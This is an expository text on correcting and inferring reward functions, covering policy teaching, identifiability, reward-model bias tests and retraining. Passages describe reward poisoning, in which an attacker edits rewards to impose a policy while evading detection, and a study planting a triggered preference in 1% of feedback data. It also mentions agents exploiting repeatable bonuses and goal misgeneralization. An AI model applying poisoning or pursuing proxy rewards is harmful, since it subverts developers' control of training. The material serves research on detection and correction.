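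The size of the smallest edit depends on Δ, the largest shortfall in any state. The shortfall is the value of the best alternative minus the value of the wanted action, plus the required margin ε. If size means the largest change to any single reward, the smallest edit lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. The robot's choice of route is a single decision, so γ is 0 and both bounds equal ½Δ. With a margin of 1, the shortfall is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. The smallest edit is therefore 1.5, which lowers the value of crossing to 7.5 and raises the value of going round to 8.5. The owner's penalty of 3 is twice as large because it changes only one of the two values.

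With γ at 0.9, the bounds are 0.05Δ and 0.95Δ, so when rewards accumulate over many steps, tiny changes to each reward can be enough. Ma and colleagues simulated a vehicle that learned to drive from 400 recorded steps. They changed the recorded rewards by a total of 0.73, compared with an original size of 112.94 on the same measure, and the vehicle learned to drive to a different destination. In two grid mazes, edits of about 12% and 3% of the original size made the learner take a different route.

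### From teaching to poisoning

Research on this problem began with incentives. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied how to influence an agent one cannot command, such as a student whose teacher wants them to form better study habits. The teacher can add rewards to some states, within a budget, but cannot add punishments. If the teacher knows the student's own rewards, a linear program finds the incentives that make the desired policy strictly best while using the least of the budget. Zhang and Parkes called this *policy teaching*, and Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) developed it further in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*.

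About a decade later, security researchers used the same mathematics to study *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker alters rewards so that a learner adopts the attacker's policy. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* treats teaching and poisoning as closely related. Teachers and attackers solve the same kind of problem, but a teacher keeps the change small to save money, while an attacker does so to avoid detection.

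The problem is easy only because somebody has already chosen the policy. In a companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) let the teacher look for whichever policy is best for the teacher within the budget. They prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof turns the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack when each has a weight and a value, into a question about which items the teacher can get an agent to carry within the budget. An observer who wants "better behavior" without specifying what the system should do in each state faces this harder problem.

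*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares editing the rewards with editing the dynamics, the rule by which actions lead to new states. For the garden robot, editing the dynamics would mean changing the garden, for example by putting up a fence, which is an input intervention. The paper measures success by average reward per step and shows that the wanted policy only has to be compared with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, this leaves 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

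The reward problem is convex and always has a solution, whereas the dynamics problem is generally not convex and may have no solution. For example, if every state and action earns the same reward, no change to the dynamics can make an optimal agent prefer one policy to another. In a simulated chain of four states, no change to the dynamics could produce a margin above 0.85, while reward edits worked at every margin tested. In a chain of 100 states, the reward calculation took 0.8 seconds and the approximate dynamics calculation took 157 seconds. These results suggest that reward edits are easier to calculate, but they assume that the editor already knows the agent's reward and can change it.

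Rakhsha and colleagues also studied agents that are still learning, which occasionally try bad actions. A bound on how often such an agent departs from the wanted policy is inversely proportional to the margin. The researchers recommend changing only the rewards of unwanted actions. This can require larger changes, as the robot's flower penalty did, but the agent encounters them less often as it learns. Similarly, the robot no longer incurs the owner's penalty once it has learned to go round.

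### When no reward edit is available

An edit is guaranteed to exist only if every reward can be set separately. Zhang and Parkes attach rewards only to states, and they give an example of a policy that no such reward can make strictly best. An agent can stay in either of two states, A or B, or move to the other, and somebody wants it to stay wherever it is. Staying in A is strictly better than moving only if A is worth more than B, while staying in B is strictly better only if B is worth more than A. Ma and colleagues attach rewards to actions in their version of this example, so a bonus for staying solves the problem.

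Inferred rewards often have few adjustable terms, which limits the possible edits in the same way. The robot's reward has one term for the goal and one for steps. Changing the value of the goal alone cannot make going round better than crossing, because both routes reach the goal and the longer one loses reward for two extra steps. The owner needs a term for flowers, which the observer may have had no reason to include.

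*Linear MDPs* are a standard class of problems in which a fixed set of features determines both rewards and transitions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a convex program that decides whether an attacker can impose a given policy in such a problem at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the program's optimal value is negative, at least one standard learning algorithm resists every such attack. Other families of rewards also limit which policies an attacker can impose. Ma and colleagues' simulated vehicle could only learn policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so they had to choose the attacker's target from among these.

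### Rewards that fit the same behavior

If the goal is worth 10, crossing is the robot's best choice for any step cost between 0 and 10. To cover this whole range, the owner would have to raise the goal's value to 30 and set the flower penalty at 20. How much an observer can narrow such a range depends on how the robot chooses.

Some differences between rewards never show up in behavior. The best-known kind is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) writes the shaped reward as

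R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that enters a state gains its potential, and pays it back on leaving. Over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. If the gate has a potential of 5 and every finished run has a potential of 0, the robot's options are worth 4, 2 and −5 instead of 9, 7 and 0, and it still crosses.

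The other kind, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose crossing the bed leaves the robot muddy half the time. A reward of 9 either way produces the same behavior as a reward of 18 for arriving clean and 0 for arriving muddy. Results that never occur can have any reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. They then work out how much each behavioral model reveals:

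- A Boltzmann-rational policy, or one that maximizes causal entropy, determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. This assumes that the observer knows how random the policy is.
- An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state. Any reward with the same best actions fits equally well, even if it ranks the remaining policies differently.

An observer can infer how much worse the other options are from how often the robot makes mistakes. If the robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and a step costs 1, it goes round about 12% of the time. If a step costs 4, it goes round about once in 3,000 attempts. An observer who watches long enough can tell these cases apart, but couldn't if the robot always crossed.

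### Which errors an added edit survives

How much this ambiguity matters depends on whether somebody replaces the system's reward or adds to it. If the owner can load R′ into the robot's planner in place of the old reward, the robot will go round even if the observer was wrong about the penalty for a step, because the old reward no longer has an effect. But the error will affect what the robot does elsewhere. A robot with a penalty of 4 per step would not walk three steps for a prize of 10, but it would if the observer's estimate of 1 were installed.

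Somebody who offers incentives, or adds a term to a reward that they cannot read, has to make the change in proportion to the agent's own rewards. Zhang and Parkes give the example of five dollars off the price of a car, which will not sway the buyer. They contrast incentives with earlier work in which an engineer extracts a reward from an expert and gives it to a machine. That engineer can use any reasonable reward that fits.

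Let R* be the system's true reward and δ = R′ − R the calculated edit. After the edit, the system's reward is R* + δ. An error in the inferred reward R matters if the best policy for R* + δ is not also the best policy for R′.

If the true reward is R* = R + F, where R is the estimate and F is a shaping term, the edited system has the reward R + F + δ = R′ + F. This is a shaped version of R′ with the same best policies, so the edit works as calculated. The same argument covers redistribution as long as the dynamics stay the same, because adding δ leaves the averages of the redistributed part at zero. In the shaped version of the garden, a flower penalty of 3 changes the values from 4, 2 and −5 to 1, 2 and −5, so the robot goes round the flowers.

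An error in the estimate's scale, however, changes the effect of an edit. If the true reward is k times the estimate R, adding δ gives the edited system the reward kR + δ. This ranks policies in the same order as R + δ/k, so the edit is in effect divided by k. If all the robot's rewards are twice as large as the observer thinks, crossing is worth 18 and going round 14. A penalty of 3 lowers crossing only to 15, so the robot still crosses. No fixed penalty is large enough for every possible k.

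A small k can also make the robot behave wrongly. In a second garden, the only way to the goal is across the bed, and the owner wants the robot to cross when it has no other route. The observer predicts that with a penalty of 3, crossing will still be worth 9 − 3 = 6. If the true rewards are a fifth as large as the inferred ones, crossing is worth 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, and the robot stays at the gate.

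An unknown β causes the same problem, because a wrong guess rescales the inferred reward, as it did for the mouse's cheese. Skalse and Abate count a wrong β as harmless because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. A correct ranking is enough for training a new system on the inferred reward, but not for adding a correction of the right size to an existing system.

An edit is least reliable when the true reward shares only its best actions with the estimate. The edit has to raise the wanted action above the one the system currently prefers, so its size depends on the gap in value between them, which optimal behavior does not reveal. The robot with a step cost of 4 is an example. An observer could require the edit to work for a whole set of possible rewards, as robust recourse does for a set of causal graphs. The problem would remain convex because each reward only adds more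 linear constraints. For step costs of 1 and 4 and a margin of 1, the smallest such edit raises the goal to 13 and sets the penalty at 9. Raising the goal further, to 20, adds little protection. It moves the upper limit on step costs for which the edit works from just over 4.3 to 4.5, above which the penalty is too small.

### A small edit can be a large change

The distance ‖R′ − R‖ is a poor guide to how much behavior will change. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward by a million moves it very far on the usual measure but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A tiny reward and its negative produce opposite rankings, even though they are very close together. The smallest edit may therefore not be the one that changes the system's behavior least.

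STARC metrics are a family of distances between reward functions. They remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same length, and then compare them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward when the other is correct.

Another option is to measure the change in behavior directly. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the policy closest to the current one that achieves a chosen return. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimizes

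|J(π) − target| + k × D(π₀, π)

where π₀ is the original policy and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how differently the two policies choose. The number k sets how much the difference counts. This changes the policy's own weights and leaves the reward as it is, so it avoids having to predict what a new reward would do. On the other hand, it requires a known reward to measure the return, and a target return does not specify which behavior should produce it. A flower-loving owner would have to express the wish in some other way.

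### When the surroundings change

Even a correctly calculated edit can fail if the dynamics differ from those used to calculate it. With a step cost of 1 and a flower penalty of 3, going round the flowers is worth 1 more than crossing them, so the robot goes round. If a shed on the path lengthens the way round to six steps, going round is worth 4 and crossing is worth 6, so the robot walks over the flowers again.

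A less obvious problem is that a change in the dynamics can expose differences between rewards that previously had no effect. In the garden where crossing leaves the robot muddy half the time, suppose the true reward is 0 for arriving clean and 18 for arriving muddy. The average is 9, so the observer's estimate predicts the robot's behavior perfectly, and a penalty of 3 makes it go around. After heavy rain, crossing leaves the robot muddy nine times in ten. Crossing is now worth 16.2, or 13.2 after the penalty, so the robot crosses.

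Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the dynamics, however slight, some rewards that fit the old behavior equally well are as far apart as possible under the new dynamics, with a STARC distance of 1. This holds for any behavioral model whose predictions are unaffected by redistribution, which includes all three standard models.

The same holds for the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. The shaping terms cancel only if the agent discounts at the same rate as the shaping formula. Suppose that an observer's reward contains a shaping term for γ₁, and the agent discounts at γ₂. The sum along a run is then

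−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part acts as a real reward for visiting states with a high potential. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a potential of 100 on the garden path becomes a bonus of 10 for each visit. Because behavior at the old rate puts no limit on Φ, even a small difference between the rates can produce a large bonus.

These worst-case results show that behavior in one environment cannot rule out rewards that diverge badly in another, but an observer might still have good reasons to think such rewards unlikely. For example, a robot built to deliver parcels probably has no hidden reward of 18 for mud. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 paper in which Cao and colleagues showed that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

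### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

So far, the robot has chosen the best available option or come close. A robot that looks only one step ahead makes its decision in a different way. It compares crossing, which reaches the goal for a value of 9, with the first step along the path, which loses 1 and doesn't lead to the goal as far as it can tell. It therefore crosses, as a robot that plans ahead would.

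With the goal worth 20 and a flower penalty of 9, the edit that worked for both step costs fails on the shortsighted robot. The robot computes 20 − 1 − 9 = 10 for crossing and −1 for the path, so it crosses. The observer had the right reward and an edit with a safety margin, but the margin covered only errors about the reward, not errors about how the robot plans.

How much error an inference can tolerate depends on the behavioral model and on what the observer needs. If the observer needs only the best actions, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model still identifies them when the real policy takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. If the observer needs the full ranking of policies, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. The optimality model tolerates no error in either case. Slight mistakes about the discount factor or the dynamics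 can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, for the reasons given above.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that learning the behavioral model and the reward together from the same behavior always admits degenerate solutions if the learning method favors simplicity in the two combined. For example, a robot that maximizes R behaves exactly like one that minimizes −R. The difference matters when somebody edits the reward. A penalty of 3 lowers the minimizing robot's score for crossing from −9 to −12, which makes crossing even more attractive to it.

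### Mistaking a means for an end

People and machines often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them for her health, she might be happier with healthier ice cream. This is the difference between *reward*, which a state provides in itself, and *value*, which also includes the rewards expected to follow.

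Marklund and colleagues say that an inferred reward conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is now the degree of conflation, between 0 and 1. They give an example with three states. An agent starts in a common state, which provides no reward and which it leaves with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on leads to a goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

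With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose an observer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because people are pleased to get there. Under this estimate, staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns about 1.03. An agent trained on the estimate therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

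Standard methods can introduce the error by themselves. Learning from comparisons usually assumes that people judge a short clip by the rewards in it. If they also consider where the clip ends, the method attributes the later rewards to the final state. When people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the method recovers the value function exactly, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. The proofs assume that people know the true values and choose by a particular formula, and the result about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit its most rewarding states but can easily linger in states that merely lead to them.

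Potential shaping can use the value function itself as the potential Φ. When Ma and colleagues tried this in a two-state problem, the learner found its original policy in a single step of calculation. Adding value to the reward is harmless in this case because shaping subtracts the potential when the agent leaves a state. Adding the value as an ordinary reward involves no such subtraction, so an agent can keep collecting it.

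An editor can create the same problem deliberately. Instead of penalizing flowers, the robot's owner could offer a bonus of 9 for walking along the path. Going round would then be worth more than crossing the flower bed, by 16 to 9 if a step costs 1 and by 7 to 6 if it costs 4. This is also a smaller edit than raising the goal to 20 and adding a penalty. But suppose the robot can collect the bonus every time it walks the path. If a step costs 1, each pass earns it 9 − 3 = 6, and it may walk back and forth without reaching the goal. Taking back the whole bonus at the end of the path would stop this, but it would also turn the bonus into potential shaping, and the robot would cross the flower bed as before.

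Conflation also leads to unnecessary edits. Suppose an observer concludes that the robot finds the flower bed rewarding in itself. If somebody then moves the goal to the near side of the bed, the observer will expect the robot to keep walking into the flowers and will recommend a penalty, although the robot no longer has any reason to go there.

### Learning from an edit that fails

An observer who can try an edit on the system can learn from its response as well as its past behavior. Zhang and Parkes think a reward that only fits the observed policy isn't enough for choosing incentives, because the right incentives depend on the actual size of the agent's rewards. In their procedure, the observer guesses a reward that fits, calculates incentives for it, offers them and watches the response. If the agent does something unexpected, the guess was wrong, and the new behavior also rules out other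 rewards.

The same reasoning works with penalties. Suppose the owner knows that the goal is worth 10 but not what a step costs. The robot's original behavior is consistent with any cost between 0 and 10. The owner tries a flower penalty of 3, and the robot still crosses, which implies a cost between 1.5 and 7. With a penalty of 9, the robot stays put. Going round must therefore be worth no more than 0, so a step costs at least 3.33. The owner now knows that no penalty will make the robot go round unless the goal is also worth more. The owner guesses that a step costs 4 and sets the goal to 20 and the penalty to 9. If the guess is right, the robot goes round. An edit that works for every remaining cost needs a goal of only 22 and a penalty of 15, instead of 30 and 20.

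For a chosen target policy, Zhang and Parkes prove that the procedure ends after a finite number of rounds, either with incentives that work or with proof that none exist within the limits. In simulations of the harder problem, where the teacher must also find the best policy, it needed few rounds with up to 20 states and five actions. The guarantee assumes that the agent plans optimally, that its own rewards stay the same, and that it adds the incentives to those rewards without considering how its response will affect later offers. An agent that considers this could hold out for a better offer, although Zhang and Parkes report that a simple rule can still teach such an agent if it is patient enough. The procedure also requires a system that responds to added rewards while it runs, so a frozen network would have to be retrained each round.

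## Testing what a learned reward model responds to

The garden robot's reward had a few terms, each with a clear meaning, so its owner could see which one to change. A reward model trained on human comparisons is a large neural network with no such terms. A developer who suspects that it favors long or flattering answers has to test whether it does, and by how much, before correcting it, because the correction may otherwise target a property that has little effect on the score.

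### Changing one attribute at a time

The obvious check is to sort responses by the attribute and compare average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimate:

naive estimate = average score with the attribute − average score without it

This measures a correlation. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that dislikes typos and ignores sentiment will still appear to prefer positive reviews. The developer needs the average treatment effect instead:

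ATE = E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ]

Here x is a prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are two versions of one response that differ only in that y₁ has the attribute. Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each response, so researchers instruct a language model to write the other by changing only the attribute.

Language models do not follow this instruction perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls exact counterfactual texts intractable and treats rewrites as approximations. In Reber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was told to change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, and calls it plausible that this extends to OpenAI's models. If so, comparing a person's text with GPT-4o's rewrite partly measures the reward model's response to GPT-4o's style.

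### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by comparing two rewritten texts. GPT-4o first rewrites a response to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. RATE averages the difference in score between these two rewrites over many responses, without using the original response's score.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos along the way, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The two methods give different effects for starting with a vowel:

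- one rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- two rewrites: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

The errors cancel under two assumptions. The first is that the score is a sum A(w, z) + B(e), where w is the attribute, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and e is whatever it changes by accident. The difference between the two rewrites is then

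[A(1, z) + B(e₂)] − [A(0, z) + B(e₁)]

The second assumption is that accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The two B terms then have the same average, so only the effect of the attribute remains.

One of the paper's sample rewrites suggests how the second assumption can fail. To make a response about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o changed "is able to" to "is unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the meaning. Some of that drop is probably due to the changed claim rather than the more negative tone. Rewriting twice cannot remove this error, because it occurs in only one direction.

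On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller one for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model called FsfairX with one from the company NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity, which is a risk of correcting a reward based on a correlation.

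Adding an attribute to responses that lack it can change the reward model's score by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it. A developer who worries that training will make short answers longer therefore needs to measure the effect of lengthening them.

### Explaining a single comparison

RATE estimates the average effect of an attribute that has already been chosen. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start from one pair of responses and look for changes that would reverse the reward model's preference. A language model finds the words relevant to each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute and the other response to be better. They call a rewrite a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and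 a semifactual if it does not. In their example about school exams, making the preferred advice vaguer lowered its score but kept it above the other response, while making it encourage cheating dropped it below.

The main evaluation measured how well the method finds such rewrites. For 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, it found counterfactuals for both responses 69%, 80% and 33% of the time, compared with at most 26% for two simpler methods. Its rewrites also stayed closer in meaning to the originals than those of the simpler methods. This doesn't establish that the named attribute caused the reversal, because each text goes through the rewriter only once.

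Better evidence on that point comes from the *preference flip rate*, the share of comparisons in which rewriting a response to change an attribute reverses the model's preference. Only one of the three reward models had trained on harmlessness data. On that dataset, it was most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes, as expected. The method also revealed a fault in this model. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, making the preferred response disrespectful to the user raised its score.

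A flip rate is harder to use for setting the size of a correction, because whether a preference flips depends on how far apart the two scores initially were. The same change in score can flip one comparison but not another.

### Rewards for sequences of actions

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the test should vary a path rather than a single state, because changing one state could produce a situation that no sequence of actions leads to. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore shows two short paths that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the other lane, a user can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving.

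A search procedure picks the pairs, favoring short, similar paths that differ in reward, add something to earlier examples, start where the choice of action matters, and look like behavior the reward would encourage.

Wehner and colleagues tested this on a reward function they had inferred from 1,000 expert runs through a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations and had it predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, which corresponds to 36% of the variance. The network learned more from explanations produced by the search than from randomly generated ones. The study covers one reward function in one environment, and the researchers point out that it doesn't show whether the explanations would help people.

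Even predicting rewards perfectly would not be enough to determine what to correct. Potential shaping can give different rewards to two partial paths that end in different places, without changing which policy is best. An explanation of that difference would be true of the reward function but irrelevant to the agent's behavior.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

Fixed lists of attributes can miss what a reward model responds to. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to propose its own explanations for why one response scored higher than another, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." The small model first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. Another language model then tests each explanation by adding the behavior it describes to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. An explanation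 passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, by any amount. Further training favors explanations that pass.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs with three explanations each. The table gives the success rates for FsfairX, the reward model from the typo test.

| Source of explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes (Jiang and colleagues) | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
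| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| RewardExplainer, before training on test results | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| RewardExplainer, after | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

On two other reward models, the best versions of RewardExplainer reached 41.43% and 45.32%, compared with 35.00% and 38.11% for GPT-4o.

The same explanations worked far better in a task that involved no editing. A language model that saw the two responses and one explanation picked the higher-scoring response 91.56% of the time. A feature can therefore reliably distinguish the preferred response even when changing that feature doesn't move the score as predicted.

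Requiring the first edit to raise the score and the second to lower it protects against some rewriting errors. If the rewriter always fixes typos, for example, the first edit is more likely to pass but the second is less likely to. The test can still miss errors that depend on the direction of the edit. One of He and colleagues' examples tests whether the reward model favors answering directly before giving context. The question is why cattle can fly, and the weaker response confusedly mentions cattle having "wings or the ability to fly." The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, which made the response more correct as well as more direct, and the score rose by 2.73. In the stronger response, the edit moved a correct answer to the end, and the score fell by only 1.31.

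### What a success rate below half means for corrections

A developer who corrected the reward model based on a random one of these explanations would more often than not be acting on a claim that had failed the test. Some failed claims may still be true, because a clumsy edit can hide a real effect. Some of the successes are probably luck, since the test counts a score change of any size. If edits with no real effect raised or lowered the score like independent coin tosses, a quarter of false explanations would pass. If true explanations always passed, a success rate of 48.44% would then mean only about 31% of the explanations were true. The coin-toss model is crude (the fixed attributes passed less than a quarter of the time), but it shows why the success rate is not the share of correct explanations.

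The low rate matters less if developers use the test as a filter and discard explanations that fail. This requires extra rewriting and doesn't show how large the correction should be. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, one explanation was that the reward model favors clarifying the context to avoid misunderstanding. Adding such a clarification to one response raised its score by 5.56, while removing it from the other lowered that score by 0.33. Both results count as successes, but they would suggest very different corrections.

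He and colleagues kept only the explanations that passed both ways on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters, and grouped them into suspected biases, such as padding and needlessly formal language. They then added each bias to responses that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the response people preferred higher.

Training on the targeted data raised the accuracy of a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2% to 78.7% on a test of resistance to such tricks. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not require the explanations. On a second test, which measured bias, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%. The score on a test of general judgment fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. All of these tests measure the reward model, not a language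 model trained on its scores.

### From the score to a trained policy

Even if an attribute raises the reward model's score, changing the attribute's weight may not change a policy trained on that score. Reber and colleagues say it is not clear how effects on the score translate into effects on the policy.

In one idealized case, the link is exact. Suppose that training maximizes the average score minus λ times the policy's divergence from the reference model, and that it runs until no further improvement is possible. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt, the trained policy π and the reference π₀ then satisfy

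log[π(a) / π(b)] = log[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / λ

How much an attribute's effect on the score changes the policy depends on λ. If an attribute is worth 0.5 points and λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the answer that has it over the one that doesn't by about 148. If λ is 5, the factor is only about 1.1.

Actual training stops short of this ideal and learns from the responses that the policy happens to produce. If the policy almost never produces an attribute, changing that attribute's weight has little effect. Attributes also tend to occur together. A developer might remove the reward for length and still get long answers, because the reward model still rewards detail, and detailed answers are longer.

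Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured how a planted preference affected both the reward model and the trained policies in one experiment. They planted it in 1% of the training data, so that feedback favored an odd pattern, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a certain marker. The marker raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on the other. In the trained policies, it raised the pattern's log-probability by about 0.08 and 0.12, making it roughly 8% and 13% more likely.

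Chen and colleagues call this lossy transmission and estimate that 17–23% of the signal survives. That percentage is a ratio of log-probabilities to reward points, so rescaling the reward would change it, and it isn't a general rate of loss. The effect also varied between training runs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean policies, their audit on the first dataset detected the planted preference in only 67% of the policies trained on it.

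Training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one tests the second claim directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BiasReducer*, and the policy trained on the corrected reward produced less padding and flattery.

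## Replanning and retraining on a corrected reward

A planner that reads its reward at every decision is the easiest kind of system to steer by editing its objective, and some robots work this way. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method for correcting a robot arm that carries objects across a table. The robot gives each possible path τ a score:

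R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Here Φ(τ) is a list of features of the path, such as how close it comes to a laptop, and θ gives each feature a weight. The robot multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and takes the path with the highest total.

Suppose the robot is carrying coffee and its owner tells it not to spill any on the laptop. A language model, GPT-4o, edits the list of features. It adds the distance to the laptop if the list lacks it, and widens this to cover all electronics if that seems to be what the owner meant. It also removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then estimates new weights from demonstrations and plans again, without having to retrain a network.

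In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the worst path and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when an addition was enough, but 0.69 when a scenario needed all three kinds of edit. Results were erratic when GPT-4o rewrote the whole list in one step. It scored 0.99 in a scenario that needed an addition and a removal, but 0.64 in one that needed just an addition.

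In another simulation, the arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they collected irrelevant features and fitted the latest table too closely. A planner therefore guarantees only that behavior follows from the edited reward, which may still be wrong.

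Twelve study participants rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers had told them which preference to convey. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works less well for unusual personal preferences. It also uses what people say only to learn which features matter, not how much they matter, so asking the robot to stay even further from the laptop does not increase the laptop's weight.

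### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards as Python code, another form that people can read and edit. A language model writes several candidate reward functions from recordings of an expert. A search procedure rates each candidate by how well it separates the expert's states from those of a random or half-trained agent. The language model then revises promising candidates using examples they scored wrongly, and the search keeps the best versions.

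The researchers tested this in BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes with doors, keys and balls. With eight expert runs per task, the search found functions that scored every expert state above the others. Another method, which trains a neural network as the reward, did worse on most of the tasks reported, even with 2,000 runs per task.

Anyone can edit such a reward function, but Sapora and colleagues train a neural network on it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so an edit takes effect only after retraining. Training can fail even when the reward is correct. In one two-door task, a correct reward gave so little guidance along the way that the agent got stuck. The language model then rewrote the function to reward progress toward the goal, and the agent learned the task. In another task, agents trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 35% for agents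 trained on the inferred reward code.

Whether retraining produces the calculated policy therefore depends partly on features of the reward that make no difference to which policy is best.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Training can also produce a capable agent that pursues something other than its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known example, which dates from 2022. An agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent acts competently in new situations but toward a goal its designers did not intend.

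The reward was already correct, so no correction to it would have helped. Making the coin worth ten times as much would not have changed what the agent learned either, because running to the right collected the coin every time. The agent needed to train on levels where the coin was somewhere else.

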